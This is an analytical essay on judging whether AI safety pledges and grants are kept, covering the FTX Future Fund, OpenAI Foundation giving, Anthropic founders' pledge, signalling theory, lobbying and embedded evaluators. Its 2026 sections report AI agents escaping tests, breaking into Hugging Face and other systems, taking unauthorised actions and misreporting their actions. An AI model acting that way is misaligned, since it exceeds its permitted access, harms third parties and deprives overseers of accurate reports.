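The FTX Future Fund seemed much better at paying what it promised. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues backed it in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. Its staff planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. They reported about $132 million in grants and investments by the end of June, and about $160 million by September. An assessor who checked the fund's record that autumn would have found that it had passed its minimum in four months and reported this publicly.

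In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them. The fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, including the misuse of customers' deposits.

The fund therefore paid out less than the $160 million it had committed, and recipients had to return some of that money. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover certain payments it made before it collapsed, and FTX's new managers asked recipients to return money voluntarily or risk a lawsuit. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that had received a large share, agreed to return everything it had received from FTX in 2022, about $27 million. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems follow human intent,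 returned a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

The people who ran the fund appear to have been sincere. They chose the recipients, sent many of them money, and then lost their jobs along with everyone else. Checking their intentions or how quickly they gave out money would not have helped a grantee, because the weakness was in the fortune behind the fund. When a donor's wealth comes from one person's company, an assessor should look for the company's audited accounts and treat a grant paid in instalments as dependent on the company's survival.

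### What the OpenAI Foundation has given

The OpenAI Foundation has an enormous endowment but only a short record of giving, and little of that giving so far is clearly for AI safety.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* on 24 March that the foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Some of that $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion. Even if all of it did, the foundation would need 25 years to fulfil the larger pledge at $1 billion a year. Taylor gives no deadline for that pledge and doesn't say how the money will be split between health and AI resilience. The $1 billion of subsidised access for cyberdefence counts towards neither commitment because it comes from the company, not the foundation.

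Headlines differ on the purpose of the foundation's $1 billion. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) mentions safety and health, while Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026) describes a plan to soften job losses. Each headline mentions only some of Taylor's four areas. One of them, AI resilience, covers the effects of AI on children, protection against biological threats and the safety of AI models. Taylor describes the work on model safety as independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research.

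A broad definition of AI safety includes protecting children from chatbots and preparing for a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI. The biological programme also covers natural outbreaks. Preparing for those is valuable, but money spent on it won't fund research on how to keep control of AI systems. An assessor should therefore ask how much of the money is for model safety, and leave the share blank until the foundation publishes it.

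The grants made so far show why this matters. In 2024, according to Observer, the foundation disbursed about $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on superalignment. Those two grants come to about a quarter of the total. (Anyone who wants to check them should start with the nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year.)

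In 2025 total grants from OpenAI's nonprofit rose to about $41 million, but $40.5 million of that went to 208 community organisations through one programme, the People-First AI Fund. That left roughly half a million dollars for everything else, allowing for rounding. The nonprofit therefore spent almost nothing on AI safety grants in the year it became the richest charity in the country.

The OpenAI Foundation kept both of its promises to community groups. It pledged $50 million in September 2025, and its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that a second round of $9.5 million completed the sum. The recipients include charities that relieve medical debt and look for new uses for old medicines, and a journalism institute. The foundation then promised another $50 million for 2026, opened applications in June, and named 163 recipients on 1 October in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

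The larger programmes announced in 2026 are also mostly for other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation have a joint $50 million programme to help cities use AI in public services. Mentat lists $250 million for research on spreading the economic gains from AI, which needs checking against the foundation's own announcement. Together with the $59.5 million for community groups, these programmes come to between $435 million and $485 million, depending on how much of the cities programme Rockefeller pays for, and none of that money is for making models safer.

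The foundation has made other grants too. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. TMTPost attributes the figures to the tax return, which can't be right because the return covers only 2025, so they may have come from the foundation. If they are correct, more than half of the approved money was for grants outside the programmes above. Some of those grants may well be for model safety, since the foundation has a programme for it and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September, as the OpenAI Foundation announced.

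Whether the foundation has kept its $1 billion promise depends on whether "invest" means approving grants or paying them. It approved $1 billion in grants more than three months early. It has paid out several hundred million dollars, and the rest is due by 24 March 2027. Either way, this is a reasonable start for an organisation that made its first full-time hires in March.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, considers the pace too slow because $1 billion is less than 1% of a stake then worth close to $200 billion. A private foundation would have to spend 5%, or about $10 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it, and a new team that tried to give away $10 billion in its first year would waste a lot of it. But the case for patience is weak if the foundation's leaders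 believe Altman, who has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, by the end of 2026. In that case, money for safety research is worth much more now than in 2040.

Another question in the report is whether the foundation is paying the company's bills. In June the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their own businesses. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid, the grant saved the company money and added nothing to the cause. By the same reasoning, a foundation grant for testing OpenAI's own models should count for less than one for safety research that no developer has a reason to fund.

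### The pledge by Anthropic's founders

The pledge by Anthropic's seven founders is revocable and its dates and recipients are still open, so it is barely past the first stage in the table. The pledge described at the time of the listing covers 80% of the founders' personal equity in Anthropic, but in a January 2026 essay Dario Amodei wrote that they had pledged 80% of their wealth. The two amounts are nearly the same as long as almost all the founders' wealth is in Anthropic shares. They would differ if a founder sold half her shares and invested the proceeds elsewhere, because those investments would be part of her wealth but not equity in Anthropic. A founder could remove the doubt by stating a number of shares and a date.

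The listing should make some transfers easier to see. A founder who is a director or senior executive will have to report gifts of shares, so a large gift soon after the restrictions on selling end would be the first hard evidence in the pledge's favour. A founder without such a role may not have to report anything, and a gift made before the listing might not appear in these reports. If the shares go to a donor-advised fund, the founder can no longer take them back, which removes much of the worry that the pledge is revocable, but the public would then need to watch the fund, which is harder.

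It is unfair to count the lack of large payments against the founders until they can sell. They also can't control the share price, and a 21% fall, like the one in the first three days, would take about $24 billion off the pledge's value at the IPO price. But they can control how much they tell people. A schedule for even a tenth of the money would let safety organisations start to plan without limiting the founders' flexibility much.

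### How signers of the Giving Pledge have done

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Like the later promise by Anthropic's founders, it is a moral commitment with no legal force.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, found in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) that 32 of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in the first year were still billionaires. Their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. The institute found that Laura and John Arnold were the only living original signers who had already given away enough to fulfil the pledge. Of the 22 American signers who had died, it judged that eight had kept their promise.

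The Giving Pledge organisation called the study misleading, saying it relied on incomplete data and left out some forms of giving. The objection is partly valid, because donors can give through companies and anonymous funds that no outside researcher can trace. A living signer can also reply that the pledge isn't due until she dies, so a growing fortune doesn't show that she has broken it. That reply doesn't apply to the 14 signers who, by the institute's count, had died without giving away enough to fulfil it.

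Part of the dispute is over when money counts as given. The institute estimated that the original signers had given about $206 billion, of which roughly 80% went to private foundations, often their own. A signer can fairly count that money as given because she can no longer spend it on herself, but a charity waiting for a grant can fairly object that it has received nothing. For recipients of AI safety funding, the figure of eight out of 22 may even be too optimistic, because a donor could keep the Giving Pledge in full without giving anything to AI safety.

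### Donors who change their minds, and one who paid early

A donor can also turn against a cause without breaking a promise. PayPal cofounder Peter Thiel gave more than $1 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger that advanced AI could escape human control, when few rich people had heard of the problem. By 2025 he had come to see the movement to restrain AI as a danger itself. In lectures that year about the Antichrist, he named the institute's cofounder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as the sort of person who might fill the role, because Yudkowsky wants to halt a field of science.

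Thiel could change his mind about future gifts, but his early ones had already paid for research. This is the practical argument for asking a sympathetic donor to pay now. A pledge spread over twenty years depends on the donor keeping the same opinion throughout and on the recipient not changing either. Neither is a safe assumption in AI, where people's views have changed a lot in five years.

A donor can tie a pledge to a volatile asset and still let outsiders check it. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who funds work on existential risks, particularly AI, promised grants for each year from 2020 to 2024 worth at least 20,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether at its lowest price that year. He counted only grants to the organisations that would use the money, so money he moved into a fund of his own didn't count. According to his published accounts, he owed about $24 million for 2023 and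 funded $44 million, and owed $42 million for 2024 and funded $51 million.

These are his own figures, and a careful assessor would check some of them with recipients. But the formula leaves very little to argue about, because it specifies a quantity, a price, a deadline and what counts. Using the lowest price also let him promise a large amount without the risk of owing more than he could pay after a crash. Anthropic's founders could adopt almost the same wording, with their own shares in place of ether.

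| Pledge | Promised | Paid out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding donors, 2015 | $1 billion, no date | About $130 million |
| Musk's part of it | Up to $1 billion | $38 million, on his testimony |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | $100 million to $1 billion within the year | Less than the $160 million committed; recipients returned some |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion, no date | Part of the next row |
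| OpenAI Foundation, March 2026 | At least $1 billion within a year | Several hundred million dollars by December, with $1 billion approved |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their equity, no date | Amounts and recipients still open |
| Tallinn, for 2024 | $42 million | $51 million |

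## Weigh what the pledge costs and what its maker gains

Jaan Tallinn says he funded $51 million of grants for 2024. Outsiders can learn more about his intentions from those grants than from anything he has said about AI safety, because a donor who didn't care could say the same things but would have little reason to give away the money. Most evidence is harder to interpret. A company that pauses training a model gives something up, but it may also win praise, keep its staff and delay a new law.

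### Words that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so that sincere and insincere people can make it equally well. Cheap talk can still be informative. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker whose interests match the listener's exactly can credibly reveal everything she knows, but if their interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing useful. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that between these extremes, the better-informed party reports only a range within which the truth lies.

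Suppose a developer knows how many weeks of safety testing its new model needs, and a regulator knows only that it is between 0 and 12, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants to order exactly the right amount, and the developer would like one week less. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would always subtract a week, so the regulator can't believe them. But it can believe a cruder report of "under eight weeks" or "over eight weeks". It would then order the middle of the reported range, which is four weeks or ten. A developer whose model needs exactly eight weeks would like seven, which is equally far from four and ten. A developer whose model needs less time prefers four, and one whose model needs more prefers ten, so none of them gains by lying. With a one-week disagreement, the regulator can't believe any finer report. If the developer wanted to skip three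 weeks or more, the regulator couldn't believe even the crude report.

A vague statement can be honest, and how far to believe it depends on how much the developer's interests overlap with the public's. Both want to avoid a disaster that would ruin the developer too, so a company's statement that it doesn't want its models to escape deserves belief even without other evidence. But they disagree about how many months of sales are worth giving up to reduce the risk, and a statement alone is much weaker evidence on that question.

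### Acts that an insincere maker would avoid

In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence explained how some acts, known as costly signals, can be convincing when words are not. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if she learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find a degree too hard to get.

An act separates sincere makers of a pledge from insincere ones only if it costs the sincere less than they gain from being believed and costs the insincere more than they gain. If being believed is worth 10 to both, for example, the act must cost the sincere less than 10 and the insincere more than 10.

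| Cost to the sincere | Cost to the insincere | Who acts | What outsiders learn from the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | Only the sincere | Who is sincere |
| 1 | 1 | Both | Nothing |
| 12 | 14 | Neither | Nothing |

In the top row, a sincere maker has a net gain of 4 from acting, while an insincere one would lose 4. When the act costs everyone 1, sincere and insincere makers both have a net gain of 9, so both act and nobody can tell them apart. If it costs sincere makers 12 and insincere ones 14, neither acts, and an assessor would be wrong to take the sincere makers' inaction for insincerity.

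An expensive pledge is evidence of sincerity only if it is a greater burden for an insincere developer than for a sincere one. A month of extra testing might cost two developers the same amount of money, but the one that cares about safety also gets a result it wants, which partly offsets the expense. Spending that is equally unwelcome to everyone, such as on an expensive conference, mostly shows who can afford it.

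Sincere and insincere developers may also benefit differently from a pledge. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that an aggressive state would gain more from being trusted than a restrained one would, because it plans to exploit the trust. An insincere developer could likewise gain more than a sincere one. If it expects to gain 20 by winning regulators over, it will make the pledge even though doing so costs it 14.

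Signals also lose value over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI companies signal good intentions, lists several problems with these signals, including that they are easy to fake and that perverse incentives change their meaning. Publishing a system card set a company apart when few developers did it, but it earns little goodwill now that customers and journalists expect it.

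### Paying now, or paying for a broken word

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders send to other states: sinking costs and tying hands. A leader who mobilises troops sinks a cost, because she pays for the mobilisation whatever happens next. A leader who makes a public promise ties her hands if voters will punish her for breaking it.

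Tying hands can separate people who will keep a promise from those who plan to break it, even when making the promise is free. Suppose that being believed is again worth 10, and that the penalty for breaking the promise, in lost customers and angry staff, is 14. Someone who plans to break it would end up 4 worse off, so she won't promise. If the penalty is only 3, she would end up 7 better off, so she will. Someone who keeps her word never faces the penalty, which is one attraction of this kind of signal.

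*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI and added two more mechanisms.

| Mechanism | When the maker pays | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
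| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by its later conduct | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Most pledges to AI safety are attempts by their makers to tie their own hands, so they are only as strong as the penalty for breaking them. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff, but he notes as a puzzle that this logic doesn't hold in every real case. For AI companies, part of the explanation may be that the penalty is often small. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and in July the AI Safety Index panel gave it the same grade as before, still the best of any company. Bad publicity that would end a minister's career may do a chief executive little lasting harm, and CSET warns that companies may think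 about the downsides of a signal differently from governments.

Sunk costs have the opposite weakness. A developer that has built an expensive testing laboratory has shown it was willing to pay for one, but it can still ignore the results, because the money is gone either way. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, and suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. A developer could do the same with a deposit that it gets back only if it keeps its pledge, much as the smoke ball company put £1,000 in a bank. Patell and Guest caution that such arrangements are largely untried between states and that the deposit would have to outweigh the gain from cheating. A company worth a trillion dollars might therefore have to deposit a very large sum.

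### Why a sincere pledge can decay

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can announce the best available policy and later have good reason to abandon it, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government promises inventors a monopoly through patents to encourage invention. Once the inventions exist, the public would be better off if the government cancelled the patents and let anyone use the inventions.

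A pledge of restraint can follow the same pattern. Suppose its total benefits to a developer are worth 10 and keeping it will cost 6, but 7 of the 10 comes in the first year, when researchers join the company and legislators shelve a bill. By the time the developer has to hold back a model, it has only 3 left to gain and still has to pay 6. Breaking the pledge is then more profitable than keeping it, even if the managers meant it when they made it.

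Other changes can also make a pledge harder to keep. If a rival catches up, a three-month delay that would once have cost a company some sales might now lose it its lead, a worry reflected in the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. New investors may want faster growth than the founders did. An approaching share sale makes a missed launch more damaging, but it does the same for a public safety failure, so it could make the pledge either harder or easier to keep. These pressures were immediate in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares while they argued about whether to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

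Patell and Guest use "power shift" for a change in the balance of power after a promise, and "type shift" for a change in the promisor's aims. Staff departures can cause a type shift. By August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams. Anyone relying on a pledge these people had worked on should have asked who was now responsible for it, although their departures don't show that the company's aims had changed.

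To estimate how quickly a pledge will weaken, an assessor can write down when its maker receives each benefit and when it has to make each sacrifice. A developer that has to earn a government contract again every year has a continuing reason to behave well, but once it has received everything it wanted, its only remaining reasons are its conscience, its reputation or the law.

### What an insincere maker stands to gain

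The benefit of being believed consists of several things, and a single pledge may bring only some of them:

- Recruits, and staff who stay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if it didn't pause.
- Goodwill among customers, investors and journalists. A study from Fudan University describes how Anthropic has repeatedly cited its limits on military use until they became part of its brand.
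- Delayed or milder regulation, if officials conclude that companies can police themselves.
- Restraint by rivals, who may slow down in return and so protect the maker's lead.
- Advertising. A company that says a model is too dangerous to release is also saying that it is very good.
- A better position in court, where the company can point to the care it took.

A sincere maker receives these benefits too, so receiving one proves nothing about motive. It is more useful to compare the total benefit with the cost. A pledge that brings large gains at once and costs little until much later is the sort that an insincere maker would choose.

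### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In early August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. The company had also put its largest planned training run on hold.

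OpenAI writes that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. A company can call something expensive whether or not it was, so an assessor needs figures. OpenAI does estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Fortune (2026) reports an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which doesn't include the cost of the pause. Work on customers' products continued throughout.

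The delay was also short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large training run restarted on 28 August. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the release of Astra itself began on 3 September, and that OpenAI claimed it surpassed Anthropic's best models. OpenAI lost some weeks but didn't obviously fall behind its competitors.

Even a company that cared only about itself would have had good reasons to pause. Its agents had just broken into another firm's computers, and if it had left its own systems unchanged, the next victim would have had a strong legal case against it. Patching those systems was ordinary self-protection. Holding back the large run while it gathered evidence about how models behaved is harder to explain as self-protection, so it is better evidence of concern for safety, though the delay lasted only weeks.

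Altman presented the pause as keeping an old promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if models outran safety work. Helen Toner, a co-author of *Decoding Intentions*, called the pause a positive sign. Her praise counts for more than most because she was one of the OpenAI directors who voted to fire Altman in 2023, and she has little reason to flatter him. Freedman also thinks the effort is legitimate, but says how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment from inside the company.

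### Anthropic's quieter pauses

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents that led to the pause. In three of them, which Anthropic had reported on 30 July, Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. In another, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions online during a test.

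*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, because a company can suspend some kinds of training without pausing work on a model. But anyone who read only the mid-August statement would have got the wrong impression if the suspension was already under way, as seems likely from the dates.

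The secrecy helps to rule out publicity as a motive for the pause, since Anthropic didn't tell anyone until afterwards. Anthropic may still have disclosed the pause for publicity, since OpenAI had just received praise for its own. Nolan (2026) then described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a step.

The sacrifices are again hard to measure. Suspending training slows a model's progress, but suspending outside tests sacrifices little for safety, because it mainly deprives the company and the public of information about the model's dangers. The clearest sacrifice is staff time. Gizmodo reports that from early April Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic gave up a lot of product work to do this, but the move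 also protects its own secrets and its customers' data, and any software company with valuable secrets might do the same.

Anthropic later admitted in its assessment of the incidents that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". An insincere company would rather keep that quiet, particularly before selling shares. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose bad news, so self-interest could also explain the admission.

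### The September pause and the shelved model

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This pause was shorter than the one in August but covered more of the company's work. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting on 1 October.

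By then OpenAI was examining reports that its agents had also reached systems of the United Nations and the Australian government. Another escape could have been disastrous for the company, so even a cynical management would probably have stopped. The decision to restart could have been better evidence of sincerity than the decision to stop, if OpenAI had made it depend on outside approval. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had not verified OpenAI's fixes for weaknesses they had found in an earlier review.

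During this pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. In tests the model misreported its actions more often than its predecessor. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so OpenAI gave up a product that improved on its predecessor in at least one respect.

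The timing made this a bigger sacrifice. OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, and Anthropic released a new model on the day the news came out. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the improvement from one version to the next. It also kept the underlying model for further training, and some of the work may reach customers in a later version.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* lists several pressures that could explain why OpenAI shelved the model even if the company had no concern for safety. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. The model may also have been a bad product, since customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions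 and misdescribes its work.

Of OpenAI's three decisions, the one to shelve the model is probably the best evidence of sincerity, because the model was nearly ready to sell and no court had yet forbidden it. But in all three cases, caution also served OpenAI's interests. An insincere company with good legal advice might have made the same choices, so they should raise an assessor's confidence in OpenAI's intentions only a little. They are better evidence that OpenAI can stop work when it decides to, which an assessor could not have assumed.

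### When the selfish choice was to give in

Evidence about sincerity is stronger when safety or principle conflicts with immediate self-interest. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in early 2026 because it refused to drop its limits on military use, which comes closer to such a conflict than any of the pauses. On 27 February, according to Fudan University, the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

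Anthropic could have ended the dispute by deleting a few clauses. It went to court instead, and it was still suffering the consequences in September, when the Pentagon affirmed its ban on one of Anthropic's models. The refusal improved Anthropic's reputation with some customers and recruits, and its leaders may not have expected so harsh a response when they refused. Still, a company that had adopted the limits only for show would probably have given way once the threats became serious.

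The dispute is weak evidence about Anthropic's other promises, since the company dropped its commitment to pause in the same month. A company that is willing to lose a customer for one principle can still refuse to give up its lead for another.

### Calls for regulation, and what companies lobby for

A company that asks for strict rules is offering to take on a burden, if it wants the rules to pass. Rubio-Licht reports that in September 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis had proposed a standards body modelled on American brokers' self-regulatory body, and Elon Musk called for rival companies, including Chinese ones, to test each other's models.

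These calls could be sincere, but they required fairly little sacrifice from those who made them. OpenAI had already said it would bring in such evaluators, so the bill would mainly impose the same burden on its competitors. Musk's plan depends on several Chinese companies cooperating. The Trump administration had also made clear that it didn't share the industry's view of the risks, and a company loses little by supporting a law it doesn't expect to pass.

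One way to check is to look at lobbying. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives figures from federal filings for the first half of the year, when Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million. In the third quarter Anthropic spent another $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These were records for all three. (The $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog's total. The filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods.)

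A subject listed in a lobbying filing doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a given measure, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Anthropic has spent more than OpenAI this year, but it could have spent the money asking for stricter rules, looser ones, or some of each. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability, but the filings can't establish that.

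The amounts spent on lobbying are also weak evidence of a company's priorities. OpenAI's spending in the third quarter was about a millionth of investors' valuation of the company in November. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, yet no one has treated that sum as a measure of its attitude to AI safety.

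The filings are more useful for working out what to ask each company. Anthropic's filings include the AI provisions of a child safety bill, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act and a bill that would make data centre developers pay for their electricity costs. OpenAI's include safety oversight, security assessments of advanced models and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. An assessor can ask each company for the letters and proposed amendments it sent about each bill, then compare them with its public statements. This is necessary for the antitrust item, for example, because companies may need such protection to warn each other about dangers, but badly written protection could also help them collude.

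Older cases show what a contradiction might look like. ControlAI contrasts Anthropic's call for governments to create testing and auditing regimes with its lobbying against the testing and auditing proposed in a California bill, and OpenAI's support for regulation with its lobbying to weaken the European Union's rules. In Anthropic's defence, it wrote to California's governor in August 2024, after the legislature had amended the bill, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company can sincerely want regulation and still object to a particular draft. The charge of contradiction is stronger if the company opposes every draft that would have any force, or if its amendments would remove a duty it publicly called for.

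When a company calls for national rules, it also matters what those rules would replace. In October 2025, the AI industry was pushing for a federal law that would override the states' AI laws, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. A company that supports a modest federal bill may be asking for more regulation than Congress has passed so far, but less than its own state already requires.

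Lobbying reports leave out election spending, which appears in separate filings and may come from executives personally. Transformer describes two efforts to elect politicians friendly to the industry, one by the group Leading the Future and one by Meta. Its writer, Shakeel Hashim, doubts that such spending wins as many elections as people think, but to judge sincerity we only need to know whom the donors tried to elect. If a company's leaders ask for strict rules and also fund campaigns to defeat the candidates who propose them, the donations are better evidence of what they want than the public requests.

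### If safety is good for business

Many people conclude that a pledge is insincere once they learn how its maker profits from it. Anthropic's April 2026 decision to withhold its Mythos Preview model from the public is a good case for testing that conclusion. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model, judged its hacking abilities too dangerous for broad release, and gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare.

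There is also a commercial case for the same decision. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that leading laboratories lose billions of dollars building models that open-source developers, mostly Chinese, then copy cheaply. A model that few people can use is harder to copy. Chips are also scarce, so a company that already can't serve all its customers loses fewer sales by restricting access. The announcement also publicized how capable the model was.

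The commercial case makes the act less informative about what Anthropic would do at a real loss, but none of this shows that Anthropic was lying about the danger. A restaurant owner who keeps her kitchen clean because sick customers don't come back still intends to keep it clean. Ayres and Klass count self-interest as evidence of intent, and the cheap talk models support this, since people have least reason to mislead those whose interests they share.

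A pledge that rests on self-interest can therefore be sincere and reliable while the interest lasts. Someone relying on Anthropic to hold back dangerous models should find out what would end that interest. The commercial reasons for holding back will weaken if Anthropic has spare chips and a rival is already selling something comparable. A decision to hold back a model then would be far better evidence of sincerity than the one in April.

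## Check what outsiders and staff can see from inside

The companies' own files contain the answers to several questions that earlier pledges left open. OpenAI's budgets would show how much computing power the Superalignment team received, and Anthropic's records would show whether it ever held the exercises on pausing that it had promised. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, records and staff, could check these files. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting such evaluators in, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match him. Their promise could help outsiders check the companies' other promises, but it is itself a pledge, and by November the two companies had delivered very different versions of it.

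### What an inspection can establish

An inspector with good access can find out what a company did, what it spent and what its people wrote down at the time. That would settle many arguments about broken promises, because they often depend on facts that only the company knows. Three months of OpenAI's records on who got which chips would be better evidence than all of Kahn's anonymous sources.

Motive is harder to inspect. A memo written the week before an announcement, saying that the company would never keep the pledge, would be excellent evidence of insincerity. But few people write such memos, and executives who expect inspectors will write fewer. Inspectors are more likely to find the indirect signs that Ayres and Klass list, such as a promise that nobody prepared to keep. A favorable report is also evidence only about the period it covers, since a company that is keeping every promise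 in November may drop one in February.

A check that finds no violations is much stronger evidence if the evaluator chose what to examine. Suppose a company has promised to get its safety team's approval for every internal use of an unreleased model, and has used the model 2,000 times. An evaluator picks 60 of those uses at random and finds an approval for each. If 5% of the uses had lacked approval, the evaluator would have had only about a 5% chance of picking none of them, so the company is probably keeping its promise nearly all the time. If the company picked the 60, the same result shows only that it could find 60 approved uses.

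Evaluators also need time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days there at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". They still learned a good deal that the public hadn't known, but investigators can't rule out much in six days.

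### Who inspects, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators from a field of only a few dozen organisations, and people with the right expertise have often worked with the companies or know people who do. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies, but according to NPR, it said in one of its reports that free use of their products and early access to their models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. It also disclosed that it shares a building with some of the companies' staff and that some of its own people have close personal relationships with those staff.

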